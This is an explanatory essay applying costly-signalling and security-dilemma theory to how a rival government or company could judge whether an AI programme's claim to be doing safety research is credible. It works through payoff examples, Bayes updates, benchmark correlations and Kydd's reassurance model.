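# Costly signals that could make an AI safety research claim credible to a rival

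## Why would a rival doubt that an AI programme is doing safety research?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems under human control and prevent them from doing serious harm, while capability research aims to make them more powerful. A government or company that announces a safety programme is claiming to do safety research, but a rival often has little evidence beyond the announcement, which a deceiver could make just as easily. Scholars of international relations have long studied the same problem with weapons. One solution they propose is the costly signal, an action that would be more burdensome, or less worthwhile, for a deceiver than for an honest party. They call the party making the claim the sender, and the rival who must decide whether to believe it the receiver.

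A claim about safety research may come from a state or a company, and rivals tend not to distinguish sharply between the two. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats it as safe to assume that China watches OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as American government laboratories. It adds that leading Chinese firms must help their government on request. A foreign government is therefore likely to interpret a company's description of its own research as a statement about national power.

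A developer can be sincere and still look insincere. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged AI developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Two months later, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put Anthropic's pace at around twice that of a year earlier. These facts are compatible, since a company can want everyone to slow down but decline to do so alone. Anthropic wrote in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift under a coordinated slowdown. A suspicious reader will still see a company asking others to slow down while it speeds up. That reader could not check the details, because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI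 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

Companies have begun to give each other more concrete information. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve in reply to one from OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before any later training. A falling curve lets outsiders follow a developer's progress, but it doesn't show them what the progress is for.

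### What a disbelieving rival might do

The mildest response to doubt is to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) models the competition for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) as a trust dilemma. Every state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it believes that others will, so disbelief alone can start a race that no state wants.

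An example with invented payoffs shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose a state gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while the other races. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for racing, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds one half. If being left behind is a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92%. A state that is 85% confident in its rival's restraint would then still race.

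It would also have reason to hide its own work, partly to protect any lead it hopes for and partly to keep its laboratories from becoming targets. A stronger response would be sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. When one state tries to gain sole dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks et al. think this already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

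According to one argument, labelling AI work as safety research may not reassure a rival. A state that loses control of a powerful AI endangers everyone, but a state that keeps control of one threatens the survival of its peers. Successful safety research removes the first danger and leaves the rival facing a powerful system that obeys its owner.

Katzke and Futerman argue that this logic could lead to war. If superintelligence could undo a nuclear deterrent, an adversary might judge a limited attack on chip plants and data centres less risky than waiting. The adversary would have to attack before the system was finished, and so would be acting on early and probably weak evidence.

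An objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers is that states have little reliable evidence of a rival's progress. MAIM works only if states can tell which projects to sabotage, and the signs they would watch (computing power, chips, data centres) are poor proxies for progress. Better algorithms can matter as much, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 with a strong model that cost far less than its American counterparts. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow, and the work is spread across many sites. Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing it, so monitoring itself raises tension. False alarms and missed advances are both dangerous. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design altogether.

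Claims about safety research are especially easy to doubt. A satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are testing a model's honesty or training its successor. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to understate its progress, and it could do so by claiming that its work is only safety research.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. States that want only to be safe can therefore still frighten each other. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony, whatever the British intended.

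Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell a posture meant for attack from one meant for defence. Together, these two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma exists, but both sides may be able to feel secure at once. |
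| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible. Peaceful states can act differently from aggressors, and an attack gives warning. | Doubly stable. |

Beliefs about these variables matter as much as the facts. In Jervis's account, Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world because its leaders thought attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. He wrote that they would have been living in the doubly stable world if they had understood the technology they had.

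Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars were already disputing whether offensive arms could be separated from defensive ones. Spain's Salvador de Madariaga said that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that practical people could still recognise the clear cases on either side, even without a fine line between them. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. Fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, so a state that relies on them is little threat. But he conceded that context can change whether a weapon counts as offensive or defensive. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973, for example, depended on anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive.

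*Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a short essay by the researcher Alex Ray, applies the scheme to AI. It treats capabilities, roughly the power to take strategically important actions with AI, as offence, and safety, roughly the assurance that AI systems in use pose no catastrophic threat, as defence. Advantage then depends on which investment gives an organisation a strategic edge, and posture on whether outsiders can credibly see how the organisation divides its effort. Ray judged that, if the analogy fits, AI is in the doubly dangerous world, where capability work gives the greater strategic edge and outsiders can't tell it from safety work.

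Ray held the fort analogy lightly and said it felt weak. One reason to agree is that a fort protects its owner from the neighbours, whereas safety research protects everyone, including rivals, from the developer's own AI. A rival should in principle welcome that research. But it follows from Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that a more controllable system is also more usable, whereas a fort doesn't improve its owner's weapons. Ray also found it hard to think of convincing cases in which a safety posture brings an advantage that the appearance of one would not. An organisation that looks careful attracts recruits, partners and public support. If he is right, a developer could gain from falsely claiming to do safety research even if it had no rival to deceive.

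### Why the two kinds of research overlap

The case for placing AI in the row where postures look alike is that researchers' everyday work can make a model both safer and more capable. In training on human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Developers use this method to make a model refuse dangerous requests and follow its user's intentions. But people also prefer competent answers, so the training rewards competence too. Kaplan describes the reinforcement learning stage, which includes this method, as teaching models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be honest and harmless.

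Interpretability researchers study which patterns inside a model correspond to which ideas, and which steps lead to an answer. Their work might let a researcher catch a model that is planning to deceive, but it might also show an engineer why the model goes wrong in a long proof and suggest a fix. It is hard to say how often such fixes follow, and safety research probably overlaps less with capabilities research here than it does in work on human feedback.

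In automated alignment research, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, run experiments on how to make AI systems do what people intend. The skills this requires overlap almost completely with those needed to make AI more capable. An agent that can form a hypothesis about why a model lies, write the code to test it and interpret the result can do much the same for a hypothesis about why a model learns slowly.

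According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), ordinary AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. This difference holds up fairly well, and a rival could look for it in finished results. It is harder to see in work under way, because showing that nobody can make a model design a weapon requires trying very hard to make it design one. Jervis described the same problem with submarines. A state that wants to keep its missile submarines hidden has to study how an enemy might find them, and what it learns would also help it hunt the enemy's submarines.

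Overlap also matters after the research is done. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour can raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because whoever holds the system can use them. It recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of such dual-use risks. It also proposes a research programme on preventing an AI takeover without building such control. This work would presumably alarm a rival less, though it would lose much of alignment research's usefulness to its funders.

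### How far safety scores track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used a model's position on it as its capability score. They then ranked the same models on a range of safety benchmarks, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely these rankings matched the ranking by capability (the Spearman correlation).

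| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, with grading meant to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions; also used in supervision research | 77.7% |
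| Chatbot Arena | Human votes between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and several "safety" tests correlated with general ability more strongly than that. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A rising TruthfulQA score therefore doesn't prove that a programme is doing safety work, because a bigger model would score higher without it. Rising resistance to jailbreaks is better evidence, because greater capability did not increase it.

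The figures date from 2024. The models tested included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far less capable than today's systems, so the correlations may have changed since. Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability because it lacked established benchmarks. Even with newer models, the correlations would show whether more capable models score better on a safety test, but not whether a given safety technique makes a model more capable, which is what a rival would most like to know. A low correlation therefore makes it harder to pass off a capability gain as safety progress, but it does not make the research behind the score harmless.

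Ren and colleagues also say that work from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher tends to count as safety work by default, even when a different framing and list of authors would make it an ordinary capability paper. A rival should therefore give little weight to whether the team doing the work is called a safety team.

### When the researchers are AI systems

Jervis thought the main benefit of being able to tell offensive from defensive postures was that it gave a nervous state time. An aggressor has to build and deploy offensive weapons before using them, which almost always takes long enough for others to notice and respond. Research done by people is also slow to redirect. A laboratory that wants to turn a hundred safety researchers into a capability team has to persuade them, retrain some and replace others, and a few may resign and tell outsiders about the change.

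AI agents have much less of it. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the same figure. The exact number deserves some caution because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but other evidence also suggests that AI can do more research work than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems rerun the code behind published papers and try to confirm the results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covered another of the company's experiments, in which Claude chose the next step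 at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

None of these skills is specific to safety research. A manager can redirect a thousand agents from testing a model's honesty to improving its training by changing their instructions and the queue of jobs on the chips. The switch could take hours and require no hiring, construction or purchases that a rival could spot. It also need not prompt any resignations. Even a rival with good evidence of what a programme was doing on Monday can infer little from it about what the programme is doing on Thursday.

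Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a superintelligence project would be isolated from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that states have verified arms agreements under such conditions before. This may hold for telling a giant state project from a customer-service chatbot, but it does not help much in telling apart two programmes that share models, agents and a data centre inside one frontier laboratory.

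### Three claims in one

A rival will be reassured by the claim "Our programme is safety research" only if it believes that the disclosed work is safety research, that there is no undisclosed capability research, and that the sender will not later use the results to gain an advantage over the rival. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

Suppose a state opens an institute with one declared data centre to build a detector for AI models that lie to their users. The institute then spends most of its computing power on training ever stronger models, and calls each one a test subject for the detector. The state runs no other laboratory and eventually shares everything with its rival, so it gains no lead, but its description of the disclosed work was still false.

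In another scenario, the institute builds the detector it promised and releases it publicly, and nobody uses it against the rival. Meanwhile, an unmarked data centre elsewhere in the country trains a stronger model for the army. Interviews with the institute's staff would not reveal this, because they know nothing about the other site.

The detector might also be real, with no hidden laboratory and nobody lying at the beginning, but five years later a new government uses it to make autonomous cyberweapons reliable enough to deploy against the rival. Jervis counted it among the basic difficulties of international politics that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind themselves, or their successors, to remain so. An inspector with full access to the institute on its opening day could have exposed the sham test subjects, but would have found no trace of the army's data centre,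 and could not have found the decision to build the cyberweapons because nobody had made it yet.

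## What makes a signal one that a deceiver would not send?

A rival that cannot check every part of the claim has to learn what it can from the sender's conduct, which is informative only if honest senders and deceivers behave differently. According to *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026), a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything. The common shorthand that a signal must be costly does not specify who has to bear the cost.

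How high the cost must be depends on what the deceiver stands to gain. Suppose being believed by the rival is worth 30 to an honest sender, which can then work without fear of a race or sabotage. It is worth 50 to a deceiver, which gets the same relief plus time to build a lead. Suppose also that an action costs the honest sender 10 and the deceiver 60. Taking it would leave the honest sender 20 better off and the deceiver 10 worse off, so only the honest sender would take it. A rival that knows these figures can believe whoever takes the action.

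The signal must cost the deceiver more than the deceiver would gain by sending it, not just more than it costs the honest sender. If it cost the deceiver 40, four times the honest sender's cost, the deceiver would still come out 10 ahead and would send it. Raising the honest sender's cost does not help either. If that cost rose from 10 to 35, the honest sender would stop sending the signal, and the rival would learn nothing.

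### From job applicants to governments

The argument began in labour economics. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. In its numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Any applicant can buy education, which does not affect productivity in the model. A level *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2.

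The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. After the cost of education, a less productive applicant who reaches the threshold is left with 2 − *y*\*, which is less than the wage of 1 they could get without it if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive applicant is left with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive is correct. A threshold of 1.9 separates them no better than one of 1.1 and only makes the productive applicants spend more on education.

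This result depends on what Spence called his critical assumption, that signalling costs less for more productive workers. Without it, everyone would get the same education and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Two features of Spence's labour market are missing between rival states. Both groups of applicants gain the same amount from looking productive (a wage higher by 1), so a difference in the signal's cost is enough to separate them. A deceiver with a hidden AI programme probably gains more from the rival's trust than an honest sender does, so the difference in cost must also offset that extra gain. Spence's employer also hires repeatedly, sees how the workers turn out and corrects its mistakes. A government that wrongly trusts a rival's AI programme might not get a second chance.

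Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to governments. He distinguished two ways leaders can signal their intentions. They can tie their hands, so that they face a penalty only if they go back on their word, or they can sink costs, by paying at once for something like a troop mobilisation. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits him with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling. Tying hands changes what a leader will later want to do, while sinking costs only provides evidence of what the leader already wants.

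Yoder argues that it is harder to look harmless when offering reassurance than to look determined to fight when making a threat. A leader who really will fight loses nothing by staking his reputation on it. But a state that cuts its army to calm one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, even if it never meant any harm. Honest states may therefore send only small signals, which deceivers can copy without giving up much.

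### How far a signal should move a rival

Real senders will not sort themselves as neatly as in the first example. The rival can only guess at their gains and costs, and some deceivers will have more to gain than others. What it can try to estimate is how often each type would send the signal. Bayes' rule then gives its new belief:

P(honest | signal) = P(honest) × P(signal | honest) ÷ [P(honest) × P(signal | honest) + P(deceiver) × P(signal | deceiver)]

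Suppose the rival is 30% confident that the sender is honest, and thinks that 80% of honest senders and 60% of deceivers would send the signal. Seeing the signal raises the rival's confidence only to 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6), or 0.24 ÷ 0.66, which is about 36%. If only 10% of deceivers would send the signal, confidence rises to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. The signal may be the same burden to an honest sender in both cases.

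The rival's update depends only on the ratio between the rates at which honest senders and deceivers would send the signal, so a signal is also weaker if few honest senders would send it. If 20% of honest senders and 10% of deceivers would send it, the rival's confidence reaches only 0.46.

In the case where 80% of honest senders and 10% of deceivers would act, the rival's confidence that a sender is honest falls from 30% to about 9% if the sender does nothing. An honest government might have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting military secrets, but once others know that a strong signal is available, refusing to send it makes the government look less honest.

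A nervous rival needs strong evidence. The state in the earlier example that dreaded being left behind needed about 92% confidence before it would hold back. If it starts at 30% and assumes that honesty guarantees restraint, a signal that 80% of honest senders would send raises its confidence to 92% only if fewer than about 3% of deceivers would send it.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two kinds of signal differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the amount depends on what it does later. A government that sinks costs bears them now, whatever it does later, while one that ties its hands bears them later, and only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, separated these two differences and so identified two more kinds of signal, which he called installment costs and reducible costs.

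| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an allied country | Building large facilities for testing AI models |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Promising in public to defend an ally, and losing face by backing down | Vowing in public never to use powerful AI against another state's sovereignty |
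| Installment | Later | No | Guarding and maintaining a nuclear base abroad for years | Keeping continuous accounts of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | Building bomb shelters, which recover some of their cost if war comes | Placing assets in escrow and getting them back by keeping the promise |

The base and shelter examples are Quek's. The vow and the escrow come from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which considers how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The test facilities and chip accounts come from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

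Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he warned of months of sacrifice, which was an installment cost. He also moved the families of American personnel out of the base at Guantanamo. Moving them made a war less costly to fight but no easier to win, so Quek counts it as a reducible cost. Soviet military intelligence then reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. The report was among the last intelligence Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement.

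Those gestures worked by making a threat less costly to carry out. Reassurance requires making peaceful conduct less costly than aggression, which sunk costs do not do. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, and so will always be willing to match a restrained state's sunk cost. In the figures used above, both the honest sender and the deceiver would pay a flat cost of 20, but only the deceiver would pay 40, which is the opposite of what the rival wants. No flat cost deters the deceiver without also deterring the honest sender. Installment costs have the same defect, and the sender may also stop paying them.

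This argument assumes that the two types suffer the same loss, but their losses may differ even when they spend the same amount of money. Giving a chip to an outside project is a bigger sacrifice for a state that wanted to race with it than for one that did not. An expensive gesture can therefore still be informative because of what the sender gives up rather than how much it spends.

Tying hands is attractive in theory because the sender is punished only if it breaks its word, but it is hard to find anyone who would do the punishing. Yoder notes that hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment with a more favourable result, but doubt that the penalty would be large enough to restrain a state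 on the verge of overwhelming power.

A deposit in escrow could produce costs of 10 and 60 without relying on angry voters. Suppose the sender hands over assets worth 50. Going without them costs either type of sender a fifth of their value, or 10, and a sender caught breaking its promise also loses the 50. If the deceiver is always caught, it pays 60 and the honest sender pays 10. If the chance of catching it is *d*, the deceiver expects to pay 10 + 50*d*. With 50 to gain, it will choose not to send the signal only if *d* is above 0.8.

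A larger deposit can make up for weaker detection, but only to a point. With a 50% chance of detection, the deposit has to exceed about 71, and going without that much costs the honest sender a little over 14. With a 10% chance, the deposit has to exceed about 167, which would cost the honest sender 33. That is more than the 30 it gains from the rival's belief, so no deposit works. Patell and Guest rank reducible costs among the more promising signals of restraint, but add that escrow on this scale has little precedent.

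### What Quek's experiments found

Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each person read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory, and that sending the threat had involved one of the four kinds of cost. The cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

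| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, only a high cost made the threat more believable. Installment costs had a weaker effect, and the ratings at cost 10 and cost 0 were not reliably different. Reducible costs were the only type that raised credibility at both levels. Quek suggests that people found it natural for a country to do what would get its money back.

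The steep rise in the reducible row calls for caution. Even when all four threats cost nothing, their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the descriptions must have influenced respondents. At the high cost, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same. The respondents were also members of the public judging a threat between imaginary countries, a very different task from an intelligence service judging a reassurance about AI.

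The flat response to small costs fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can suggest the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. Receivers may also fail to use the information in a signal. In Quek's earlier games, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents backed down just as often without the signal as with it.

### Signals and indices

A rival can also look for indices, which are evidence that the sender can't easily manipulate. Jervis distinguished indices from signals in 1970. As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, an actor can send signals at little cost, while indices are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Spence borrowed both terms but drew the line slightly differently. He called education a signal, because applicants choose how much of it to get, and age an index, because they cannot change it. The name of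 a research programme is a signal in Jervis's sense, while the number of chips that an outsider has counted in a data centre is closer to an index.

To learn from a sacrifice, the rival has to work out what a deceiver would have gained and whether the sacrifice would have deterred it, whereas with a verified fact it only has to know how reliable the check was. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) notes that ordinary signalling games treat deception as undetectable, and adds a detector that sometimes gives a warning when the sender deceives.

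Suppose such a detector gives no warning for 95% of honest senders and 10% of deceivers. A rival that starts out 30% confident that the sender is honest can raise its confidence to about 80% if the detector gives no warning. This holds even if a deceiver would be able and willing to make any sacrifice to be believed, which would make a sacrifice worthless as evidence.

Verification covers only what somebody checked. A count of the chips in one building does not show what is in another building or what the owner intends to do next year. A sacrifice that only an honest sender would make is evidence about the sender's aims, so it bears on conduct that nobody has inspected. A sender with a suspicious rival may well need both inspection and sacrifice, because they support different parts of a claim.

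Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Thomson's gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which a slow or unfit animal would struggle to do. Poisonous frogs advertise themselves with bright colours, which harmless frogs can and do copy. Rosenstock regards cost and unfakeability as two ways of looking at the same incentives, since making a fakeable signal costly to send can deter deceivers from sending it.

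That seems right about the incentives, but under one lens a rival's analysts have to estimate a deceiver's ambitions and budget, while under the other they have to test a measuring instrument. Testing the instrument is often easier, because they can try it on known cases, which they can't do with a foreign leader's ambitions.

Signals also become easier to fake over time. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, and the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Safety benchmarks whose scores rise with general capability can be gamed in the same way.

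AI may make signals easier to fake. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) finds that signals relying on the cost of mental effort stop working if AI lets everyone produce them as easily as the people who used to find them easiest. If AI merely halves everyone's costs, the signal can still separate honest senders from deceivers, but over a smaller range of benefits. In the example at the start, halving the costs would reduce them to 5 for the honest sender and 30 for the deceiver, who has 50 to gain and would now send the signal. A signal that convinced a rival one year could therefore fail the next, even if neither side's aims had changed.

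### Costly signals in AI policy

*Decoding Intentions* applies Quek's four kinds to AI in three case studies: military AI and autonomy, governments' promotion of AI that respects democratic values, and companies' release of large language models. Its examples of tying hands include national policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing and registration rules and test facilities. Installment costs include sustained verification of AI systems, and reducible costs include investing in more interpretable models and helping to develop standards.

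CSET defines a costly signal as one that leaves the sender worse off if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs badly, because a government that builds a test facility has spent the money whether or not it keeps its word. The definition also doesn't compare honest senders with deceivers, and some of the examples look weaker when the two are compared. A deceiver that invests in more interpretable models also benefits from them, and the cost is evidence of honesty only if an honest sender recovers more of it than a deceiver does. Test facilities raise a similar doubt, because equipment that measures dangerous abilities can also measure progress towards them.

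The most important trade-off for safety research is between transparency and security. A signal has to be visible, but making it visible may reveal private data or military secrets. Patell and Guest add that a state may want to hide details of its AI development to avoid teaching adversaries how to build more capable systems. Losing this secrecy is a cost to honest senders. If openness raised the honest sender's cost in the first example from 10 to 31, the honest sender would no longer send the signal, however high the cost to a deceiver.

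CSET also warns that a signal can have unintended costs. American statements about democratic AI, for instance, might alienate partners who do not share those values and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. Companies may think about costs differently from governments, and their interests may conflict with those of their home country. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that the choice is whether, how and through which channels to reveal a capability.

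Sending several signals can help or hurt, depending on whether they agree. CSET thinks that matching words and actions from government and industry can be especially powerful. Bayes' rule supports this in the best case, where the signals are independent. If 80% of honest senders and 10% of deceivers would send each of two such signals, seeing both raises a rival's confidence that the sender is honest from 30% to about 96%. But signals will rarely be independent. A deceiver with enough at stake to fake one is more likely to fake the other, and a state laboratory and a company under that state's influence may not count as separate sources.

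### Three tests for a proposed signal

An action can make a sender's claim credible only if a deceiver would lose more by taking it than it would gain from the rival's belief. To calculate that loss, subtract whatever the deceiver could recover, for example by reusing equipment or breaking a promise unnoticed. Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance addresses how large the gesture must be.

The rival must also be able to observe the action. Suppose a government moves its hundred best engineers from capability research to safety. A deceiver would be very reluctant to do this, so the transfer would be a costly signal if the rival could see it. But the rival sees only an announcement and perhaps a few changed job titles, which a deceiver could easily produce without moving anyone. Unless someone can confirm where the engineers are and what they work on, the rival should treat the announcement as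 cheap talk.

Finally, the rival has to ask which part of the claim the action supports. Spence noted that the same qualification can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability but not another. Even a confirmed transfer of the engineers would mainly show that the disclosed programme does safety research. It would be weaker evidence that there is no hidden laboratory, since one could have hired other people, and the government could still move the engineers back.

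## How large must a first gesture be?

A first gesture must be large enough that a deceiver would not copy it, but small enough that an honest government would dare to make it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled whether such a gesture exists. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. He developed the model in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, and applied it to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

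### Two rounds and two types

Two players play a two-round game. In each round they simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. In a contest over AI, cooperating could mean holding back from capability research, and defecting could mean continuing it. The benign player corresponds to the honest sender and the hostile player to the deceiver, but here each player both sends and receives signals.

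Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the game with these payoffs:

| What happens in a round | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The benign and hostile players lose equally from being exploited. They differ only in whether they prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player. The benign player does, so its preferences are those of a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's example, recounted in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. The hostile player's preferences are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round it does best to defect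 whatever the other does.

Each figure in the benign column is two points lower than in the earlier example of the decision to race. In a single round, a benign player would therefore still need to be at least 50% confident in the other player before cooperating.

Let *t* be each player's trust, the probability it assigns before the game starts to the other being benign. The first gesture is cooperation in round one, and its size is α, the stakes of round one relative to round two. If α is 0.2, every payoff in the table is worth a fifth as much in round one as in round two.

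### The range in which a gesture works

Suppose benign players cooperate in round one and hostile players defect. Round one then reveals every player's type, and in round two a benign player cooperates only with a partner that cooperated in round one. This pattern lasts only if neither type would gain by imitating the other. The inequalities below are derived from the published payoffs, not quoted from Kydd.

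A hostile player that defects in round one gets 2α if the other is benign, which happens with probability *t*. It has then given itself away and gets nothing in round two. If it copies a benign player instead, it gets α from a benign partner and goes on to exploit that partner for 2 in round two. But if the other player is hostile too, it loses α. It will therefore defect at once if

2*t*α ≥ *t*(α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α, which simplifies to α ≥ 2*t*.

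A benign player that cooperates in round one gets 2α and then 2 from a benign partner, and loses α to a hostile one. If it defects out of caution, it gets α from a benign partner, who will then take it for hostile and refuse to cooperate in round two. It will therefore dare to cooperate if

*t*(2α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α ≥ *t*α, which simplifies to α(1 − 2*t*) ≤ 2*t*.

When *t* is below one half, α can be at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). When *t* is one half or more, no gesture is too large for a benign player.

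With trust of one third, a gesture separates benign from hostile players if its stakes, α, are between 0.67 and 2. At α = 1, a benign player expects a payoff of 0.67 from cooperating and 0.33 from defecting, while a hostile player expects 0.33 from copying the gesture and 0.67 from defecting. With trust of 0.1, the range is only 0.2 to 0.25. Below it, at α = 0.15, the hostile player would copy the gesture, and above it, at α = 0.3, the benign player would not make it.

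| Trust before the game | Smallest gesture that a hostile player won't copy | Largest gesture that a benign player dares to make | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 | 1.02 |

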